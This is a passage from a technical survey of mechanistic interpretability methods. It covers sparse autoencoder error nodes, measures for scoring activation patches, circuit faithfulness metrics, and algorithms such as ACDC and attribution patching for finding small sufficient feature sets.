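The patch formula leaves the reconstruction error at its base value. Marks and colleagues instead include it in their circuits as a unit of its own, called an error node. They write each activation as

$$x = \sum_j c_j f_j + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $b$ is now a constant vector added to the reconstruction, and they estimate the effect of patching $\varepsilon$ just as they do for each feature. Nothing is then missing from the description of the model. If a researcher patches every feature and the error node as well, the result is $\hat{x}_{\text{target}} + \varepsilon_{\text{target}}$, which is exactly the target.

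However, one error node is not comparable with one feature. A feature contributes a single number along a fixed direction, while the error in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers that can point in any direction. If a dictionary set every coefficient to zero, the error would contain everything that varies in the activation, and patching one error node would transfer the entire difference between the runs. Counting that node as one unit would give this useless dictionary the smallest possible count.

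Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes cannot be fairly compared with neurons, so they also tested their circuits without error nodes. Removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score that any circuit could reach. Removing only those of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Ablating a few features eliminated the model's performance on their grammar task, even with all the error nodes left in place. The errors therefore carry information the model needs, but they were not enough to support this behaviour without the features.

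*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes from the first of these results that the interpretable part of such a circuit depends on an uninterpreted remainder. Studies deal with this remainder in different ways. Arora and colleagues allow an SAE's error node into a circuit if its estimated effect is above the threshold they apply to features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* fixes the error at its value on the clean input, so that inserting the SAEs doesn't change the model's output. Counts from the two procedures are not directly comparable, because in the first a circuit can include a whole error vector that counts as only one unit.

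Transcoders also need error nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) replaces each MLP with its transcoder plus an error term equal to the difference between their outputs. The resulting model behaves exactly like the original only on the input used to compute the errors. If a researcher then changes a feature in an early layer, later transcoders receive different inputs and would make different errors, but the stored errors stay the same.

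### How much the errors affect the output

Reconstruction errors can be substantial. Marks and colleagues put them at 1% to 15% of the variance in activations, and Li measured 6% to 22% for public SAEs on Pythia models. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so that error rose by about 0.47.

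*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, March 2024) reported that these errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions raised KL divergence from the original predictions by roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, in every layer of the residual stream. Shrunken coefficients did not explain the gap.

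The comparison depends on how the random errors are chosen. Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Much of a uniformly random error may therefore fall in directions to which the model is not very sensitive. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the test with a more realistic baseline. They generated pairs of random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations and moved the stream along the difference between the vectors in each pair. They confirmed Gurnee's result for uniformly random errors, but SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful against the new baseline. In layer 6, SAE errors and the baseline errors had nearly the same effect.

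Lee and Heimersheim also found that the comparison varied considerably between layers, which they don't explain. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) summarises the follow-up work more strongly, as showing that the effect disappears. The more cautious reading fits the measurements better. On either reading, an SAE error can disturb the output about as much as an ordinary change in activations of the same size, so treating it as harmless noise would be a mistake.

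The limit on feature patching is slightly different, because Gurnee removed the error altogether, while the patch formula replaces the target's error with the base run's. If the two errors are identical, the replacement does no harm. If they are equally long but perpendicular, the patched stream misses the target by $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of one error. The limit therefore depends on how similar the errors are on two sentences that differ in a single name.

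Engels and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, having used linear regression to predict SAE errors from the activations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The regression predicted about half of the error vector, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. It also predicted most of the variation in the vector's length. If the predictable part is $Bx$ for some matrix $B$, it contributes $B(x_{\text{base}} - x_{\text{target}})$ to the gap. This should usually be small when the two activations are similar, which helps with sentence pairs that differ in one name. But it depends on the very difference that the researcher is trying to transfer, so the patch may leave behind some of the information about the name.

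A larger dictionary may not solve this. Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as small ones. In the middle layers they examined, the part of the error that they could not predict linearly stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity. The predictable and unpredictable parts both harmed the model's predictions in proportion to their size. Training on narrower data seems to reduce the predictable part. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on clinical text left smaller errors in Gemma-2-9b than general-purpose SAEs did, and that the remaining errors were harder to predict linearly.

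The harm also depends on where the error enters the model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced activations with SAE reconstructions at different depths of three models. In Llama-3-8B, reconstructions were more accurate in later layers, and the rest of the model amplified their errors less. GPT-2 Small showed a much weaker dependence on depth, so late layers are not safer as a general rule. The experiments used average prediction loss on ordinary text, which may hide larger errors on a specific task.

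For single tasks, an SAE's reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how its features combine. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B, on IOI and two other behaviours, and tests how well the combined effects of features account for the model's behaviour. On IOI, the share of variance that an SAE left unexplained had almost no correlation (−0.013) with mistakes about the sign of the combined effect. Picking the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error raises the limit on what a full patch can transfer, but gives little assurance that its features will combine as their separate effects suggest.

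## Measuring the effect of a patch

Counting the features needed to change a model's output from "Bob" to "Vanessa" requires a measure of how far the patched output still is from the target. The output is a list of probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens, which can be reduced to one number in several ways. The choice of measure can change which of two patches counts as closer to the target, and therefore which features a researcher patches first and when they stop.

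### KL divergence

KL divergence compares two whole distributions. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same tokens, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The sum is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose there are only three tokens, with probabilities $y = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ in the target run and $z = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ in the patched run. Then

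$$D_{\text{KL}}(z \,\|\, y) = 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.109,$$

$$D_{\text{KL}}(y \,\|\, z) = 0.7 \ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.097.$$

Cunningham and colleagues compute the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(z \,\|\, y)$, with the patched run $z$ first and the target $y$ second, and average it over 50 IOI examples. Makou and colleagues reverse the order, putting the full model first when they compare it with a circuit.

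Each direction weights the log ratios by the probabilities of the run written first. $D_{\text{KL}}(z \,\|\, y)$ is therefore large when the patched run gives high probability to a token that is very unlikely in the target run. $D_{\text{KL}}(y \,\|\, z)$ is large when the patched run gives very low probability to a token that is likely in the target run.

The direction of the KL divergence can change which patch looks better. Suppose the target run gives "Vanessa" 50%, "Bob" 1% and all other words, treated as one token, 49%. One patch gives "Vanessa" 30% but leaves "Bob" at 21%. Another brings "Bob" down to 1% but gives "Vanessa" only 10%. The first patch is further from the target than the second in the direction Cunningham and colleagues use (0.49 against 0.37), but closer in the other direction (0.22 against 0.51). Their measure thus penalises excess probability on the old answer, "Bob",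 more than missing probability on the new one, "Vanessa".

### Logit difference, probability and accuracy

The other common measures depend only on the answer. For the Vanessa pair, the logit difference is the logit of "Vanessa" minus the logit of "Bob". The probability measure is the probability the model gives to "Vanessa". Accuracy is the share of sentences the model gets right, which can mean ranking "Vanessa" either above "Bob" or above every other word.

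A made-up model with a three-word vocabulary shows how much these measures can differ. The first three columns of numbers are logits, and the KL divergence is calculated for each run relative to the target.

| Run | "Vanessa" | "Bob" | "the" | Logit difference | Probability of "Vanessa" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 71% | 0 |
| Base | 0 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 4% | 2.01 |
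| Patch A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 24% | 0.45 |
| Patch B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 12% | 0.84 |
| Patch C | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 0.59 |
| Patch D | 2 | 5 | 2 | −3 | 5% | 2.76 |

Patch A is best by KL divergence, patch B by logit difference and patch C by probability. Patch B restores the logits of both names exactly but also raises the logit of "the" by 3, which doesn't affect the logit difference. Patch D raises the logits of both names by 2, so the logit difference stays at −3, while the KL divergence gets worse. Patches A, B and C have the same accuracy if "Vanessa" only has to score higher than "Bob", but only C counts as correct if "Vanessa" has to score higher than every other word.

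Whether a measure should ignore such changes depends on the question. A feature that promotes names in general does not help the model choose between two names, and the logit difference is meant to leave it out. A researcher who wants to reproduce the target run without side effects has more reason to use KL divergence, but the resulting count may include features that only repair the probabilities of unrelated words.

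Probability also saturates. If there are only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the right one from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds only about 1.5 percentage points. The same feature can therefore appear to have a large effect or almost none, depending on what the researcher has already patched. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for this reason. Components add vectors to the residual stream, and apart from layer normalisation the logit difference is a linear function of the final stream, so a fixed contribution has roughly the same effect whatever the baseline. Accuracy is even worse than probability for assigning partial credit, because it gives all the credit to whichever component pushes the answer over the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more suitable for confirming a finished circuit.

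The logit difference can also be misleading. In the base run "Bob" has a high logit, and any patch that damages the model is likely to lower it. If a patch made all three logits in the table equal, the logit difference would rise from −3 to 0, halfway to the target, without transferring any information about Vanessa. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They also recommend computing several measures, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures give conflicting results.

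Different measures of a patch's effect sometimes agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) located the components that make a model follow instructions, first using the KL divergence of the model's output and then using the similarity of an internal vector to a reference. It found nearly the same heads and neurons with both measures.

### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic study of these choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They restored clean activations in a corrupted run and varied both the corruption and the measure. To corrupt the input, they either replaced key tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", or added random noise to the vectors of those tokens, with a standard deviation based on three times that of the model's token vectors. They measured the effect by probability,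 KL divergence relative to the clean run, and logit difference.

One study of indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small corrupted the second mention of the subject. For example, if a prompt names Alice and Bob and then repeats "Alice", the right answer is "Bob", and replacing the second "Alice" with "Bob" makes the right answer "Alice". The study then patched each attention head in turn, averaged the effect over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect.

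| Corruption | Measure | Helpful heads detected | Harmful heads detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced name | Logit difference | 5 | 2 |
| Replaced name | Probability | 5 | 1 |
| Replaced name | KL divergence | 5 | 2 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 6 | 2 |
| Noise | Probability | 4 | 3 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 3 | 3 |

All of these heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, but no combination detected more than eight of the circuit's 26 heads, and each missed at least two of the three name movers. The third "harmful" head in the last two rows is head 0.10, a duplicate-token head that should help the model.

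Zhang and Nanda suspect, on evidence they call tentative, that noise disrupts the mechanism they were trying to locate. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the indirect object 0.58 of their attention on average. When a name was replaced, these heads attended in the same way but with the roles of the two names switched. When noise was added, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to the indirect object and 0.21 to the subject. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but about half of it after noise (0.49).

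The table also shows why Zhang and Nanda advise against using probability to measure a patch's effect. After replacement, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03. No patch can lower a probability below zero, so the most negative effect possible was −0.03, and a head needed an effect of −0.027 or lower to be detected. One of the two negative name movers, head 11.10, had an effect of −0.022 and was not detected. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Using probability, they then detected neither negative name mover, but they still detected both using the logit difference.

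The choice of token to corrupt mattered just as much. When they changed the indirect object and the first mention of the subject instead, they found all three name movers with most combinations, but the S-inhibition heads with none. This fits the distinction between storing a name and selecting it, since the second experiment changes which names the model has to process but not their positions.

To study factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts and patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small. Meng and colleagues had used their noise method and found that the effect was concentrated in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but found no clear peak with replacement. The noise peaks were two to five times as high as those with replacement.

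The measure also changed which token looked important. They divided the summed effects at the last subject token by those at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio below 1 means that the middle tokens had the larger total effect. With noise, therefore, switching between probability and logit difference changes which tokens had more effect overall.

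Replacement sometimes gave stronger peaks than noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, its peaks were up to four times as strong, while for multiplication the two corruptions nearly agreed. The comparison also covered two more circuits that other researchers had described. One completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Replacement found heads there that matched earlier work, whereas the results with noise were scattered. The other circuit completes the documentation of a Python function in a four-layer model. Two heads stood out in all six combinations of corruption and measure, while others stood out in only some. This suggests that the choice of corruption and measure has fairly little effect on which components rank as strongest, but much more effect on a longer list.

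Zhang and Nanda also compared patching several adjacent layers together with patching each layer singly and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect by probability, the peak from joint patching was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three, five and ten layers. The layers may have an effect together that none has alone, or patching them jointly may block corrupted information that would otherwise re-enter between them.

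They recommend replacing tokens whenever a suitable replacement exists, using the logit difference as the measure, trying corruptions at different tokens, and patching single layers before windows of layers. The Vanessa experiment follows their advice on corruption, and its measure is at least compatible with their advice, since they consider KL divergence a reasonable alternative. However, they tested only restoration, and no model larger than GPT-J.

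Later work gives stronger evidence that these choices matter than that the recommendations are right. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the settings of a gradient-based search for circuits. On the task of completing a year in an instruction-tuned Llama model, one alternative setting produced a circuit very different from the reference circuit. Only 8.6% of the connections found in either circuit were in both. That setting changed both the kind of patching and the way of combining scores across examples, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the difference.

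### Faithfulness and completeness

Zhang and Nanda rescaled the logit difference so that 0 meant the corrupted run and 1 the clean run. Researchers rescale in a similar way to evaluate whole circuits. Let $m(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model, $m(C)$ the average when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and $m(\emptyset)$ the average when everything is ablated. Marks and colleagues, who use mean ablation here, define faithfulness as

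$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is $(3-1)/(4-1) = 2/3$. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the IOI circuit, but they used the ratio of the circuit's score to the full model's, $m(C)/m(M)$, which would be 75% here. The two measures agree only if the ablated model scores zero or the circuit matches the full model. Makou and colleagues use "faithfulness" for a KL divergence, where the best value is 0, so whether a high score is good depends on the definition.

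Completeness is the faithfulness of everything except the circuit:

$$f(M \setminus C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

According to *RelP* (2025), an ideal circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. A circuit that contains only one of two redundant units scores 1 on both, so the two criteria can give different counts.

Neither score measures how far a feature patch moves the model towards a target run. After a feature patch, later units outside the patched set can still respond to the change and help produce the answer, whereas a faithfulness test ablates those units too.

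Faithfulness can fall below 0 or exceed 1 because some components, such as the negative name movers, lower the logit difference. Suppose the helpful components contribute 5 points of logit difference, the harmful ones contribute −1.5, and the fully ablated model scores 0. The full model then scores 3.5, and a circuit with all the helpful components and none of the harmful ones has a faithfulness of 5/3.5, or 1.43. A circuit with only 70% of the helpful contribution and no harmful components would have a perfect faithfulness of 1, despite missing components of both kinds. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. KL divergence penalises deviations in both directions, but it also registers changes unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

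*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a Pythia-70M circuit that handles one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence. As the researchers lowered the threshold for including features, faithfulness approached 1 slowly and unsteadily. Such a curve can cross 1 at more than one circuit size, so it is risky to take the feature count from the first crossing.

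A score below 0 means the circuit did worse than the fully ablated model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports negative scores unchanged because setting them to zero would hide that an intervention had harmed performance on the task.

The formula also becomes unstable when the full and fully ablated models have nearly the same score. If they score 1.00 and 0.95, a change of 0.05 in the circuit's score changes faithfulness by 1, or 100 percentage points. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports this problem on a task about coloured boxes, where resampling the test sentences alone could move a circuit's faithfulness by about 122 percentage points. The problem is especially likely when faithfulness is measured on a single sentence. In an example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*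 (2026), a measure of unfaithfulness rose from 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections to around 80 as the circuit grew, although adding connections should ideally only lower it. The paper attributes poor scores like this mainly to how the measure interacts with the distribution of the connections' scores, rather than to missing important connections.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, took the IOI circuit as given and changed only the test. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but had tested it by ablating whole heads. Their 87% came from averages over about seven sentences per template. Miller and colleagues varied each of these choices, keeping the plain ratio as their measure:

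| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Copy values from another sentence instead of using averages | Lower (statistically significant only for whole heads) |
| Ablate at every position instead of respecting the circuit's positions | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The test that best matches the original claim ablates connections and takes token positions into account, and its median score was well over 100%. If Wang and colleagues had used it, they might have trusted the circuit less or included different connections.

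Sentences that name the subject first, as "Alice and Bob" does, scored higher than those that name the indirect object first. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging also gave substantially higher scores than averaging the logit differences over all prompts and then taking the ratio, as Wang and colleagues did. For example, suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. The separate ratios are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

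Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and recommend reporting the worst case too. Likewise, if a set of features reaches a target average only because it overshoots on some sentences and falls short on others, its size is not the number of features needed for a typical sentence.

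Two further circuits behaved similarly. In the Python documentation circuit, ablating connections with averages gave much better scores than ablating them with values from other prompts. The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all the model's activations with averages left it at about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Values copied from an athlete in a different sport pushed the model towards a wrong answer, and accuracy fell to 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit. Miller and colleagues do not take this as a refutation, because the researchers who proposed that circuit wanted to find where recall happens, not every component involved.

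Miller and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from tiny transformers whose weights a compiler produced from known programs. One program computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". In that model, a connection from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the correct circuit has to include the connection, but copying values from another input leaves the information intact, so the circuit can then omit it. Earlier work had counted the connection as part of the true circuit while searching with copied values, and the searches seemed to fail. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, and made all three search methods work on connections, the searches recovered the circuit perfectly.

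The disagreement is therefore partly about what the task is. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if researchers want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if they take that behaviour for granted. Researchers who patch from the Vanessa sentence also take it for granted, since both sentences call for a name.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, shows that this also complicates comparisons of ablation methods. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, Mueller and colleagues searched for circuits using three kinds of replacement value and measured how far faithfulness lay from 1, averaged over circuit sizes. Values from counterfactual sentences gave a distance of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for averages and 0.30 for values learned so as to harm the task as little as possible. This is weaker support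 for Zhang and Nanda's preference for replaced tokens than it appears, because the final test also copied values from counterfactual sentences, and Mueller and colleagues expected circuits found in the same way to do better on it.

This advantage could not arise in one model, because it had been trained to carry out IOI with a known circuit and each search could be checked against the true connections. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the searches scored 0.73 with counterfactual values, 0.77 with learned values and 0.78 with averages.

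## Choosing which features to patch

A researcher can use a measure such as KL divergence to check whether patching a given set of features brings the output close enough to the target. Finding the smallest such set is much harder. If 1,000 features have different coefficients on the Bob and Vanessa sentences, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of them, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than eight billion years.

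Researchers therefore use a shortcut and report the size of the set it finds. This is an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient set. If a search finds 12 features that reach the target, the smallest set has at most 12 features but might have only 5. The bound holds only for the sentences, replacement values and measure used in the search.

A search may not find the smallest sufficient set of features, which makes comparisons between bases less reliable. Suppose a search finds a sufficient set of 12 dictionary features and another of 40 principal components. If the search worked badly on the principal components, the smallest sufficient set of them could have only 10 members. Using the same search for both bases helps, but it may come closer to the minimum in one basis than in the other.

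A set can also be too small because the researcher tested it on too few inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed units from small image classifiers as long as the output stayed within a tolerance. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, circuits tested on sampled inputs averaged 12.6 neurons, but only 19% of these circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout a small region around those inputs. Circuits proven to stay within the tolerance throughout the region averaged 15.8 neurons.

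### Why the smallest set is hard to find

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that a very similar problem in multi-layer perceptrons is NP-complete. The task is to find a set of at most $k$ neurons such that copying their values from a target input gives the target's output on each of several base inputs, while all other neurons keep their base values. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

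The search is still hard when limited to small sets. A researcher can test all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 features, but the number of possible sets rises steeply with set size. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm avoids this kind of growth in general, even for shallow networks. They also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a set that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons.

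These results concern the worst case and require the outputs to match exactly. A trained language model could have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that the problem can be translated into the satisfiability problem of logic, for which good solvers exist, so some cases may be manageable in practice.

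It is much easier to find a sufficient set in which at least one feature is indispensable. If patching no features fails and patching all of them succeeds, then adding features one at a time, in any order, must at some point turn failure into success. A binary search finds such a point among 32,768 features in 15 tests, but the resulting set may contain thousands of features that contribute nothing.

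Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" using a toy circuit with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its six units compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values it combines is 1. Combining all six units with $\oplus$ gives $x_2$, because the duplicates cancel.

| Meaning of "minimal" | What breaks the circuit | Example | Size |
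|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Dropping at least one particular unit | Units 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Locally minimal | Dropping any single unit | Units 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Dropping any unit or group of units | Units 2 and 4 | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | As above, and no smaller set works | Unit 1 | 1 |

None of units 1, 2 and 3 can be dropped alone, but units 2 and 3 can be dropped together because they cancel. Features with opposite effects might also cancel in a language model. Checking that no feature in a set can be dropped alone therefore does not show that the set is as small as possible.

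Hadad and colleagues also derive a lower bound, which applies if adding units never breaks a sufficient set. If the patch fails whenever features A and B are both left out, every sufficient set must contain A or B. After finding many such groups, one can compute the smallest set with at least one member from each, and no sufficient set can be smaller than that. In some runs on image classifiers, the circuit from a simple search was the same size as this bound, which proves that it was the smallest. Feature patching doesn't generally meet the bound's condition, because adding a feature can push the output away from the target.

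### Patching features one at a time

The most direct method ranks features by their individual effects:

1. Patch one feature, leave all others at their base values, and record how far the output moves towards the target. Repeat this for every feature.
2. Sort the features by effect, with the most helpful first.
3. Patch the top feature, then the top two, then the top three, until the output is close enough to the target.

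With $n$ features, the ranking takes $n$ runs of the model for each sentence pair, and the last step takes one more run for each set size. The weakness of this method is that it measures effects separately but then patches the features together. Suppose the goal is to raise the logit difference by at least 9, and three features have these effects:

| Features patched | Rise in logit difference |
|---|---|
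| A | 6 |
| B | 5 |
| C | 4 |
| A and B | 7 |
| A and C | 10 |
| B and C | 9 |
| A, B and C | 11 |

A and B carry much of the same information, so patching both has an effect of 7, less than the 11 their separate effects add up to. The ranking puts A first and B second, so patching in ranked order reaches only 7 after two features and needs all three. The count is therefore 3, although the smallest sufficient set, A and C, has only 2.

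A joint search avoids this mistake by measuring the remaining features again after each choice. Once A is chosen, B adds only 1 while C adds 4, so the search picks C and stops at two features. Vig and colleagues chose attention heads this way. A joint search takes more runs, however, because choosing ten of 1,000 features requires 9,955 runs for each sentence pair.

Even this search can miss the smallest set. Suppose feature D adds 6 on its own, while E and F add 5 each and 10 together. Suppose also that D overlaps with both, so that D and either one together add only 8. The search picks D first because it adds the most on its own, and ends up with all three features, although E and F alone would have reached the goal.

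### Removing features with ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the model as a graph in which connections carry values between components. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time. Each test replaces the connection's value with the value it takes on a corrupted sentence, then measures the KL divergence from the full model's output. ACDC removes the connection if the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$ and restores it otherwise. All earlier removals stay in place during each test.

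Cunningham and colleagues used an adaptation of ACDC to choose their features. The features at one layer form a flat list with no connections between them, and on such a list the procedure becomes:

1. Patch all the features and measure the KL divergence from the target output.
2. Return one feature to its base value and measure again.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than $\tau$, leave that feature unpatched. Otherwise patch it again.
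4. Do the same for every other feature, then count those that are still patched.

One pass takes about $n$ runs for each sentence pair, roughly as many as ranking the features, but each test accounts for the other patched features. In the example with A, B and C, removing features in any order while keeping the rise at 9 or more leaves two features.

In other cases, the order in which the search tests features changes the count. Suppose feature G alone is sufficient, and H, I and J together transfer the same information. If the search tests G first, it removes G because the other three are sufficient without it. It then can't remove any of those three, so the count is 3. If the search tests G last, it removes the other three first, and the count is 1.

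The threshold limits the rise in KL divergence at each step, but many small rises can add up. For example, 500 removals that each raise the divergence by 0.001 raise it by 0.5 in total. The general procedure that Hadad and colleagues analyse can apply the threshold to the total instead. They prove that one pass then gives a subset-minimal result if adding units never breaks a sufficient set. Without this condition, repeating the pass until no single unit can be removed may take on the order of $n^2$ tests and guarantees only a locally minimal set.

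Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem, because it runs in polynomial time. They consider it well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains why ACDC often gives interesting results, and why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts and vary so much between tasks and settings.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. If $M(a)$ is the output score as a function of an activation $a$, and patching changes the activation by $\delta$, then

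$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ measures how fast the score changes when $a$ changes slightly, and the estimate assumes this rate is constant over the whole patch. For a dictionary feature at one token position, the estimate is $(c_{\text{target},j} - c_{\text{base},j})\,(g \cdot f_j)$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the residual stream. Estimating the effects of all the features, however many there are, takes only one run on each sentence and one backward pass through the base run.

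The score must have a useful gradient at the starting point. KL divergence is at its minimum when two outputs are equal, so its gradient there is zero. If the starting run were also the reference, attribution patching would estimate every feature's effect as zero. The Vanessa experiment avoids this problem because it starts from the base run and measures the distance to the target.

Integrated gradients takes the gradient at several points between the original and patched values and averages the results. With ten steps, the estimate is

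$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=0}^{9} \nabla M\!\left(a + \tfrac{k}{10}\delta\right) \cdot \delta.$$

Moving the features separately takes ten backward passes per feature, while moving all the features at a layer together takes ten in total. The two methods can give different answers. If two features form an AND gate, with a score equal to their product, and both go from 0 to 1, moving them separately attributes no effect to either, while moving them together attributes about half of the combined effect to each.

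*RelP* (2025) needs only one backward pass. It replaces ordinary gradients with coefficients computed as if the nonlinear parts of the model were linear. For a nonlinear function $f$ with input $z$, the usual rule replaces the slope at $z$ with the ratio $f(z)/z$, which is less sensitive to small bends in the function.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the ordinary gradient and add a second-order correction:

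$$\Delta \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H \delta.$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score, so the added term accounts for how the gradient changes along the patch. The method never computes the whole matrix, since one further backward pass for each component gives the product $H\delta$. For large patches, it splits $\delta$ into several steps and corrects each one.

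A single number shows how these estimates can differ. Let the score be $M(a) = a^2$, and let the patch change $a$ from 3 to 1:

| Method | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1 − 9 | −8 |
| Attribution patching | 6 × (−2) | −12 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 4.2 × (−2) | −8.4 |
| Ratio rule | 3 × (−2) | −6 |
| Second-order correction | −12 + 4 | −8 |

The second-order correction is exact here only because the score is quadratic. A language model's score also has higher-order terms, which this correction leaves out.

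### Allowing for interactions

All of these estimates can go wrong when components compensate for one another. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention. Suppose a head gives two tokens attention weights of 0.5 each and a third token a weight of 0, and the values it copies from them are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the attention score of either of the first two tokens leaves the output at 1, because the softmax moves the weight to the other. Removing both changes the output to 0. The gradient with respect to each score is also close to zero, so attribution patching misses both. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined.

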